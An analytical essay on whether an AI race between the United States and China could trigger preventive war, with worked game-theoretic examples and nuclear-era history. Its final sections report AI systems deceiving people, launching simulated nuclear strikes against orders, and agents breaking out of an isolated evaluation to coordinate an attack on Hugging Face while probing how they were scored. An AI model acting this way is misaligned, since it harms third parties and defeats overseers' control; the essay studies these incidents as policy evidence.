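The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view, arguing that the party-state now regards AGI as both attainable and necessary, and intends to pursue both AGI and wide adoption. Part of its evidence is a speech in which Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. A company executive's speech is weak evidence of what the party believes. The argument is stronger where it concerns robots. According to an essay in American Affairs, some Chinese researchers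 believe that AI will reach AGI by learning from the physical world. A programme to put AI into robots and cars could therefore be an industrial policy, a route to AGI, or both.

Beijing does have one programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, and it aims to make chips without foreign help. He says that American export controls "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese system and made self-sufficiency in semiconductors a priority. So far, Beijing has visibly acted on a fear of losing access to American technology, which has already happened, rather than a fear of American superintelligence.

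Chinese observers can misread Washington too. One analysis on the website China-US Focus treats a series of American executive orders since Trump's first term as a strategy for leadership in AGI, but the 2019 order was about AI in general, and few people in government discussed AGI at the time. The analysis is one writer's unofficial view, but it resembles the American habit of reading Chinese plans for smarter factories as a race to AGI. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, condemned a discussion of such strikes by the think tank CNAS and stressed how close CNAS is to official Washington.

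### From a rival's lead to a threat to the state

Nothing in these speeches and plans shows that China's leaders now believe American superintelligence would end their rule. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, argues that they will come to believe something similar. His premise is that China will expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything comparable. He means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. He thinks this premise is about 70 per cent likely to be true.

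Before Chinese leaders concluded from an American lead in AI that they may not survive, they would have to believe that the lead will become very large, that such a lead would let the United States overcome China's defences, and that Washington would use it against them. Delaney's main argument for the first two beliefs is the intelligence explosion, which he thinks could take AI far beyond its current abilities because chips and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude.

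He adds that an American superintelligence might escape control and take power from both governments, which would be no better for Beijing than American domination. This is a good reason for Chinese leaders to fear any superintelligence, including one built in China. Leaders who took the risk seriously would want to restrain China's own companies as well as America's.

China's leaders would also have to see the danger in time. Delaney expects them to, because Chinese intelligence agencies are capable, American AI companies are probably not secure enough to keep them out, and a takeoff lasting months or years would leave time to notice. But he also points out that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and if they are wrong, American success could take Beijing by surprise. He adds that spies can find out what a model does in a laboratory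 more easily than anyone can predict how it will affect the balance of power, and that a sudden technical breakthrough might leave no time to do either.

The main argument against the premise is nuclear deterrence. Delaney accepts that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome it. Chinese leaders who agreed would have little reason to expect the United States to remove them by force.

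But nuclear deterrence applies to only half of Delaney's definition. China could keep all its missiles and still cease to be a great power if the American economy grew many times larger than its own. This would be a disaster for the party's ambitions but, as North Korea's example suggests, not necessarily for its survival. Delaney's 70 per cent covers both the party's fear of losing power and its fear of losing China's great-power status, but only losing power is an existential threat to the state. If some of the 70 per cent consists of cases in which Beijing fears only decline, the probability that it will fear for its survival must be lower.

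The estimate is also a forecast of what Chinese leaders would believe if superintelligence were at hand, so the near absence of AGI from China's current plans is only weak evidence against it. Delaney expects Beijing's awareness to grow as AI improves, although he suspects that the Chinese establishment will find talk of decisive advantages hard to take seriously. A demonstration could change that quickly. Anthropic reports that after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. This is one analyst, quoted by the company that developed the model, but the comment suggests how a visible American lead might look from China.

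The last belief is about American intentions. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes sought regime change when a government challenged its core interests. Chinese leaders could find newer grounds for suspicion in what Americans write about AI. Transformer describes a 2024 strategy from Dario Amodei in which democracies would share AI's economic benefits with authoritarian countries that became liberal democracies and confront the rest with superior military force. Anthropic takes a milder position in its 2026 paper and says it hopes for peaceful relations. But the paper is unlikely to reassure the Communist Party's leaders, because Anthropic says its quarrel is with the party rather than the Chinese people.

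Americans express the same fear about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and Anthropic calls the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good transition. Neither speaks for the government. But former officials at CNAS, an established think tank, recommend that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first.

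### The case that the race is a story

Some critics think companies and their advisers invented much of this danger. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The Transformer article, which draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, describes how people have used the idea to their advantage. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that privacy rules on facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a Californian bill on AI safety said it would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after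 he published *Situational Awareness*, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion.

An article in The Wire China argues that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI as a justification. R. David Edelman, a former adviser to Barack Obama, partly agrees. He told the Brookings podcast that in the United States the race looks like a way to justify policy after the fact, though he thinks it is more deeply built into China's politics and economics.

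Having a motive to make a claim is poor evidence that the claim is false. Companies also use the same story to argue for opposite policies that suit their own interests. Anthropic says the United States must stay ahead and should therefore sell China fewer chips, while Nvidia says the United States will win by sharing its technology with the world, which would mean selling more. The critics have funding ties too. Transformer acknowledges that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

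The Chinese documents are better evidence for the critics than the list of lobbyists, because they make it doubtful that Beijing has been racing to AGI. But they have no bearing on whether AGI would give its builder a decisive advantage, and a state could gain such an advantage unintentionally while its rival focused on factory robots.

A belief can also drive policy regardless of where it came from. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that many conflicts come from how leaders perceive a situation rather than from the situation itself. Biden's officials, for example, imposed the chip controls partly because they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Beijing responded with a national effort to make its own chips, which Americans can now cite as proof that China is racing.

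The critics accept this point and make it part of their warning. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its action plan. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

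If Washington wrongly thinks that Beijing is racing to AGI, it may rush its own work, or even consider attacking a programme that barely exists. If Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, it has little reason to attack American data centres, however fast the United States is moving. It would have one if its leaders came to believe what American companies and advisers have been saying about superintelligence.

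## Why fear of a rival's future power can lead to war

Even if China's leaders came to believe that American superintelligence would leave them at Washington's mercy, they would still have good reasons not to fight over it. War would hurt both sides, so there ought to be some settlement that both governments prefer to it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI will overcome nuclear deterrence, identified three ways sensible leaders could fail to settle. They may hide or exaggerate their strength. They may be disputing something they can't divide. Or they may know of a good settlement but have no way to hold each other to it, which is called the commitment problem.

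The commitment problem produces preventive wars. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will want better ones, and no world government exists to hold it to the old ones. Even a sincere promise doesn't help much, because the leader who made it may change his mind or lose office. In Fearon's account, the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

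*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) shows why the speed of a shift in power matters. Each year, a rising state can try to avert war by conceding some of what is in dispute, or at most all of it. These concessions are enough if power shifts slowly, but if it shifts quickly, the declining state stands to lose more than its rival can concede in time. Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as strategic territory. Advanced chips may be another example, since selling them to a rival as a concession would strengthen that rival for the next dispute.

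Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the states that start major wars are usually those with strong armed forces that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914, whose generals feared that within a few years Russia would be too strong to fight, though historians disagree about how much this fear explains the war. China could see itself as declining if the United States pulled far ahead in AI, and so could the United States if it had a decisive advantage but China was about to catch up.

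### A worked example

In a simple example, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. Each values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so having the whole thing for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One state is about to decline. If it fights now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything for good, but the war reduces its payoff by 0.3 in every period. Fighting now is therefore worth, on average, (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.9) = 2 to that state.

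Suppose the rival will be all-powerful from the next period onwards. The most it can offer for peace is everything there is to divide today, which is worth 1, because after that it will take everything, whatever it has promised. The declining state fights because war is worth 2 to it and peace is worth at most 1.

War leaves both sides worse off. If the rival has the same chance of winning and the same losses from fighting, war is worth 2 to each side, while peace would leave 10 to share, so a split of 4 and 6 would be better for both. That split fails only because the rival would have no reason to honour it after becoming strong.

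Now suppose the rival becomes all-powerful only with probability q, and otherwise the balance stays the same. If the balance holds, the declining state can still threaten war in the next period, so the rival has to leave it with 2 but has no reason to leave it with more. That 2 is worth 1.8 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.8(1 − q) to the declining state, which prefers war when q exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

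In this calculation, q is the declining state's leaders' own estimate, so if they think it is 60 per cent, they will attack even if the true figure is zero.

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of war, as the table shows.

| Cost of war per period | Value of war now | Declining state fights if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 1 | never |
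| 0.5 | 0 | never |

Some historical evidence suggests that the losses a state expects from war affect whether it fights. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examined 12 power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. War was likely when the declining state had a strategy of manoeuvre, which usually promises a quick victory, but the shift usually passed peacefully when that state had a strategy of attrition. The sample is small, however, and a government that already wants a war may choose a strategy of manoeuvre for that reason.

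The speed of the decline also matters in the example. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by five percentage points each period, from 50 per cent to zero. War in the next period would be worth 1.5 to it, or 1.35 today, so the rising state can match the value of war now by conceding 0.65 today. It can avoid war by making such concessions until it is all-powerful. But if the chance of winning drops by more than about nine points in the first period, even conceding everything isn't enough. A state that would accept losing its position over 20 years might therefore fight to avoid losing it in one year, which makes an intelligence explosion more dangerous than steady progress even if both lead to the same balance of power.

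### When war would be nuclear

If the damage from war exceeds 0.5 per period, as it surely would in a nuclear war, fighting has a negative payoff, so a state would do better to submit even if it expected its rival to take everything.

This changes only if its leaders value subjugation below zero. Suppose nuclear war lowers the state's payoff by 0.8 a period, and living under the rival's control is worth −s a period, whether after defeat or peaceful surrender. War is then worth −3 − 5s, while peace followed by certain subjugation is worth at most 1 − 9s. War is preferable only if s is greater than 1, so subjugation must be at least as bad as having everything would be good. Party leaders who expected prison or execution might feel this way, though most of their citizens probably would not.

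Even leaders who would do anything to avoid subjugation would need to think it likely before starting a war. The war in this example has a 50 per cent chance of ending in subjugation, so starting it makes sense only if q is above about 56 per cent. A small chance of an existential threat can justify a desperate act only if the act is much less likely to cause the same disaster. An all-out war with the United States does not meet that condition.

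A limited strike on a rival's AI programme might reduce the overall risk a state faces. Suppose the strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war and, if it doesn't, a 50 per cent chance of stopping the programme for good. Leaders who consider nuclear war and subjugation equally bad would then run less risk by attacking if the chance of the rival subjugating them would otherwise be above about 10 per cent. The danger of preventive war over AI therefore depends largely on whether leaders think they can strike without starting a general war.

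### What RAND concluded

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They assume that rapid progress continues rather than trying to predict the technology. They set out the variables that create pressure for preventive war and work through three scenarios in which this pressure might lead to an attack. Both the working paper and the later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

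Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, lists the four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect,
- how well the available ways of preventing it would work,
- what they would cost,
- whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable, including excessive demands it might make once it was stronger.

The worked example includes the shift and the cost, but it simplifies the other two factors by assuming that victory settles everything and that an all-powerful rival will take everything. In practice, an attack might only delay the rival's programme, and a superpower might leave its neighbours alone. Both possibilities make a preventive attack less attractive.

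According to the passages that Clark quotes, the risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops and adopts AGI first. These beliefs closely resemble the four premises of the argument for a decisive strategic advantage. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces have less reason to attack, because they think they have time to catch up.

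The finding that the risk is low makes sense because, in the study's account, a leader would have to believe several things before attacking. The shift in power would have to look decisive and irrevocable, the rival would have to seem committed to the state's destruction, and force would have to seem able to prevent this without a general war that might destroy the state anyway. A leader who rejected any of these beliefs would probably hold back. But "low" is a judgement rather than a measured frequency, since no state has yet had AGI. Even a 1 per cent chance of war between the United States and China would be a major danger, because such a war could kill so many people.

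The finding about monopolies is more surprising, since most of the debate is about China attacking the United States out of fear of its lead. The worked example suggests one explanation. A state that already had AGI would know what it was worth, so q would no longer be a guess about an unproven technology. If AGI had strengthened its armed forces, it would also lose less in a war. And it could expect its relative power to decline as soon as its rival caught up. If this is right, the United States might be more likely to start a war after winning the race than China would be while losing it.

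Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that war requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. Hostility between states has always been common, but wars between them are rare, especially in the past 80 years. Mueller sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He expects leaders to find great-power war the least tempting option because the damage it would do is so obvious. Smaller or more secret attacks may look safer, but they could still grow into a large war.

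Beijing may also not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can and count on using the technology better. An attack would then destroy the research Beijing hoped to copy. This strategy fits China's published plans, which emphasize applications, but it works only as long as Beijing expects to have time to catch up. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

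### Reasons for doubt and reasons for worry

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that preventive war is likely, but they worry about it more than RAND does. They argue that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still only a theoretical possibility, and that a strike might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. Both leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

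The nuclear reason is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. The science-fiction reason could disappear quickly, because nobody would call the idea science fiction if a rival's best systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be especially likely at that point. Leaders might then act as John F. Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Those missiles would not have given Moscow anything like a decisive strategic advantage, so leaders will sometimes seriously risk nuclear war over much smaller shifts in power. However, Kennedy began with a naval blockade rather than an attack.

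Mueller's example of strategic desperation is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off its oil, and Japan's leaders could estimate how long their navy's reserves would last. They attacked the United States, despite its far larger economy, because waiting looked worse. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel much the same. But they could not estimate how much time they had left, because nobody knows when a lead in AI will become decisive, and they would be strongly tempted to wait for better information. They would also be attacking a country that could destroy theirs within hours, which the United States could not do to Japan in 1941.

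A war could also start without anyone planning it. Fearon guesses that even if AI improved the odds of a nuclear strike succeeding, a leader would be unlikely to launch a premeditated one for that reason. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. An attack in such a crisis would be preemptive, not preventive, but a long-standing fear of the rival's AI could make it more likely. Rendall and colleagues think Taiwan is the obvious place for such a crisis, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it. An AI race might push a crisis there into war even if neither government would have fought over AI alone.

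Rendall and colleagues point out that the disbelief that keeps leaders from attacking may also lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Clark describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain how powerful AI may become, which could make leaders more willing to fight over it, or they can keep quiet and hope that powerful AI will bring stability when it arrives. Clark notes that most people would choose to inform policymakers, but doesn't think this is obviously right. Advisers could reduce the danger by explaining the limits of a lead along with its possible power, since the four premises cover only the case for attacking.

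### Why racing may provoke an attack

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence first and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime. Katzke and Futerman generalise this objection. They argue that people who favour a race assume that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, which should lead them to consider an attack.

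Katzke and Futerman allow only three ways to race without a significant risk of war:

- The rivals may not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they are not racing to build it, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The leader may keep its project secret. Katzke and Futerman think this is probably impossible for a project of the necessary size.
- The rivals may expect to win. This requires a close race, in which the United States can't be confident of winning.

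Katzke and Futerman accept that a full-scale nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as letting the United States build superintelligence. But the attacker might expect a limited strike to lead to a limited war. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear ones, and it would only have to destroy enough infrastructure to remove the American lead. The United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, so it might not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They add that an attacker with non-nuclear options may be more willing to strike, because it may expect a milder response.

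The argument has a gap, because a belief can be strong enough to justify racing but too weak to justify an attack. A government that saw a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI as insurance, but it would be much less willing to bomb a nuclear power over the same chance. In the worked example with a cost of 0.3, a rival with this belief would not fight, because the chance would have to exceed 44 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is therefore stronger against people like Aschenbrenner, who are confident that superintelligence would be decisive, than against people who want to race as insurance.

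Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The winner would first have to avoid a war, keep control of its superintelligence and prevent whoever commanded it from taking over at home. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would race only because it expected the other to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds something similar in a series of game models, where the players may have reason to cooperate once dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation are added.

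A trust dilemma is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, but it still involves a commitment problem. Each side has to believe that the other will keep holding back, and a promise to do so next year is hard to trust if breaking it would bring permanent dominance. Katzke and Futerman propose verification, arguing that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This is doubtful, because the same data centres could probably train both.

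### The American atomic monopoly

American leaders knew that their atomic monopoly could not last, but they did not start a preventive war before it ended in August 1949.

The American nuclear monopoly won few concessions from the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make Soviet diplomats more flexible at the London conference of September 1945, but they were as stubborn as before. Moscow rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin four months later. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from going further, for instance by shooting down the planes that supplied the city, but deterring a rival is much less than imposing one's will on it.

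Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic lead while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any potentially hostile country to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged giving the Soviets an ultimatum and threatening to destroy their cities if they refused. Some of the most open calls came just after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. President Harry Truman's administration disowned the speech, and Truman said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

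Morality was one reason for the refusal. NSC-68, a major review of American strategy in April 1950, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that it would probably not work. The United States had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948. A military study in May 1949 found that a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did, as the CIA's best guess in July 1949 was that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953.

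The theory can explain why Truman did not attack. War would have been expensive, and losing the nuclear monopoly would not have meant subjugation, because the United States expected to keep a larger arsenal and a much larger economy. But the case is a weak test of the theory, which could also have explained an attack by the coming loss of the monopoly. The case is stronger evidence against the idea that a state will automatically use a lead before it expires.

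The American monopoly on the atomic bomb resembles an AI lead in several ways. The United States had a head start of uncertain length, was slow to turn its breakthrough into usable military power, and had Soviet spies inside its project. One great difference is that the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China has hundreds. An American attack on China's AI programme would therefore be far more dangerous than an attack on the Soviet bomb programme would have been. Another difference is that the bomb's power was plain to everyone after Hiroshima, while the power of superintelligence is still only a prediction.

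The Soviet experience may be more relevant to China today. Stalin faced a hostile state with a monopoly on the atomic bomb, and he responded by speeding up his own programme and copying the American design. Mueller thinks Beijing might choose the same strategy as a follower in AI. But Stalin had no practical way to destroy the laboratories and factories in the United States, so his restraint is weak evidence of how a follower with long-range missiles and skilled hackers would act.

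### American plans to stop the Chinese bomb

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking the nuclear programme of China, a weaker rival, before it could produce a weapon. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the debate from declassified records. Kennedy considered a Chinese nuclear bomb a grave danger. In April 1963 his military chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of possible measures, from diplomatic pressure and sabotage to air attacks and the use of a nuclear weapon. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a treaty on nuclear tests, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

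Officials in the State Department were less alarmed. Robert Johnson, a member of its policy planning staff, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, because American forces would remain vastly superior and Beijing would be careful not to provoke the United States. He also warned that the United States might not know where all the important facilities were, that even a successful strike would only delay the programme, and that an unprovoked attack would do serious political damage. He concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify the harm and risks of an attack.

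President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers took much the same view in September 1964. They decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, but left open joint action with Moscow, or a strike if war with China broke out for some other reason. The Soviet ambassador again showed no interest in joint action. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. It did not deploy a missile that could reach all of the United States until about 1981, so the shift in power was as gradual as Robert Johnson had expected.

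China's nuclear program is a better test than the atomic monopoly because people with different beliefs faced the same facts. Kennedy, who expected the Chinese bomb to do great harm, explored an attack more seriously than the officials who expected little change, as RAND's framework predicts. The case also suggests that the threat of nuclear retaliation is not the only thing that holds leaders back, since the United States decided not to strike even though China had no nuclear weapons.

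The choice has clear parallels with AI. A stronger state with incomplete intelligence had to weigh a limited strike on a rival's programme, which might have gained it only a few years, against the risk of a wider war. But the officials who rejected an attack judged that the rival's success would change little, and nobody could safely assume that about superintelligence. An American president who believed Aschenbrenner would have to reject the main argument of Robert Johnson's paper. China's nuclear programme also depended on a small number of special-purpose plants in remote places, whereas its AI programme uses commercial data centres, and its models can be copied. An attack today would be less likely to succeed, and China could respond with nuclear weapons.

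## Uncertainty about what a rival's AI can do and who directs it

In 1964 American officials knew what a nuclear bomb could do and could expect to notice when China had one, though they did not know exactly when China would test one. A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI programme knows much less. It may be unsure how capable the rival's unreleased systems are, how close the rival is to an intelligence explosion, what the rival intends to do with its AI, and whether that AI will do what the rival's government wants. Good spying would reduce some of these uncertainties much more than others.

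After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the American monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. The essay argues that there will probably be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence, and that governments may accept only gradually that it exists.

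Even in 1949, the filters could only detect a bomb that already existed, and the CIA's forecast of the test was off by almost four years. A state that wants to stop a rival's superintelligence before it exists has to rely on a forecast.

### What outsiders can see

Chips, electricity and construction are the easiest parts of a rival's AI programme to observe. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and its power supply limits how many chips it can run. Trade records and company accounts give a rough count of the chips. Published models show what a developer could do some months earlier, but none of this evidence shows how good the developer's best unreleased model is. Two data centres can look identical in satellite images even if one uses methods a year more advanced. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the other would need three times as many chips to match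 it.

How close a rival is to an intelligence explosion depends on how much its AI speeds up its own research. This research is hard to observe from outside because it can use the same buildings and chips as ordinary commercial work. Outsiders know how sharply OpenAI increased its internal use of AI for coding only because the company published the figure. A spy inside the company would learn more, but perhaps not enough, because a rival's own researchers may not know how close they are. Cunningham and colleagues could not determine whether AI research was accelerating itself, even with productivity figures from Anthropic's own staff.

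Evidence of a rival's intentions comes from speeches, military plans, and who is allowed to use the best models. People also infer intentions from weaker evidence. The Global Times treated the White House careers of people linked to CNAS as a sign that talk of striking Chinese data centres could one day become official policy. That is a reasonable guess given how careers work in Washington, but it does not show that anyone has such a plan. Because of the commitment problem, even someone who knew exactly what a rival's leaders intend today could predict little about what they would do once they were far stronger.

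Inspections would help less than they do with nuclear weapons. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this case to show that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check independently. There are no comparable measurements for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

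A rival government may itself be unsure whether its AI will do what the government wants. Outsiders can test a published model, but a more capable one in internal use may behave differently. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which 12 models played roles in simulated crises. The models sometimes deceived people without being told to, and launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A simulation is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real command post, but the experiments show why a developer's assurances may not satisfy anyone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal workings to find out what it is doing, but Fujimoto and Benz think the field's methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

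According to the Modern War Institute essay, this problem has no nuclear counterpart. Nuclear security means controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its builders.

### How alarms add up

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is near a breakthrough. They watch for a warning sign, such as a leading company suddenly moving most of its chips from serving customers to internal research. The sign appears 80 per cent of the time when a rival is near a breakthrough, and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, because companies also move chips for commercial reasons.

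Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 rivals would be near a breakthrough. The alarm would go off for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. Since 40 of the 135 alarms would be true, an alarm should raise the analysts' estimate of the chance that a rival is near a breakthrough from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. A second, independent alarm with the same error rates would also go off in 32 of the 40 true cases and about 9.5 of the 95 false ones. If both alarms go off, the estimate should rise to about 77 per cent.

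In the earlier example of preventive war, a state with a war cost of 0.3 attacked if it put the chance of its rival becoming all-powerful above about 44 per cent. If a breakthrough always made the rival all-powerful, one alarm would leave the state's estimate below that threshold, and two would raise it to 77 per cent, enough for the state to attack. If a breakthrough had that effect only half the time, the estimate after two alarms would be about 39 per cent, and the state would not attack.

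The result depends just as much on what the analysts believed to begin with.

| Belief before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

An adviser who starts with an estimate of 10 per cent will be above 44 per cent after a single alarm, while one who starts at 1 per cent will still be below 44 per cent after two. Both may be reasoning correctly from the same evidence. Their disagreement would be hard to resolve in a crisis because no government has a record of past intelligence explosions from which to work out the right starting estimate.

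The jump to 77 per cent also requires the alarms to be independent. If both come from the same informant, or if one agency is repeating another's report, belief should stay at 30 per cent. Even if the second alarm has only a 50 per cent chance of repeating the first and is otherwise independent, two alarms justify a belief of only about 41 per cent.

This happened before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when much of the American case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whose claims were false. Assessments of a rival's AI may be especially prone to the same mistake, because a single leaked memo or benchmark result can quickly reach officials through newspapers, think tanks and foreign intelligence services, so that each seems to have found it separately.

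Analysts can also mislead a leader by reporting only the indicators that fire. If one fires and a second, equally reliable one does not, the leader's belief should fall back to about 9 per cent. A leader who is not told about the second indicator would be left with a belief of 30 per cent.

### Accidents that look like attacks

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

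*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. To the victim, hundreds of coordinated intruders could easily have looked like the work of an intelligence agency. METR could offer a non-political explanation because it could study the agents' messages and reasoning.

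Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Agents also probed US government sites in the summer of 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). Another incident that year involved the Australian Medicare portal.

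The US government can demand records from an American company and send its own experts to read them. Australia is an American ally, so if it traced an intrusion by AI agents to an American laboratory, it would probably assume an accident and expect help with the investigation. China would have less reason to assume an accident and no way to demand the records. It would have to judge by the target, what the agents copied, and whether they left when the company found out. This evidence would not be conclusive, because an agent trying to raise its test score may search for passwords just as a spy would, and a spy agency may withdraw once someone notices it.

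The company itself would hold the records that could clear it, and a suspicious government might think it had edited them. Beijing might also assume that a large American AI company was acting for Washington, and Washington would be at least as likely to assume that a Chinese company was acting for the Communist Party. According to Axios, Washington announced an AI-incident channel with Beijing in September 2026. Either government could use it to send an explanation quickly, but the channel would give the other no reason to believe the explanation.

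A third possibility is that criminals are directing the AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers. The crisis involved FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In a real case of this kind, a victim could correctly trace the attack to a foreign government's AI and still be wrong to blame that government.

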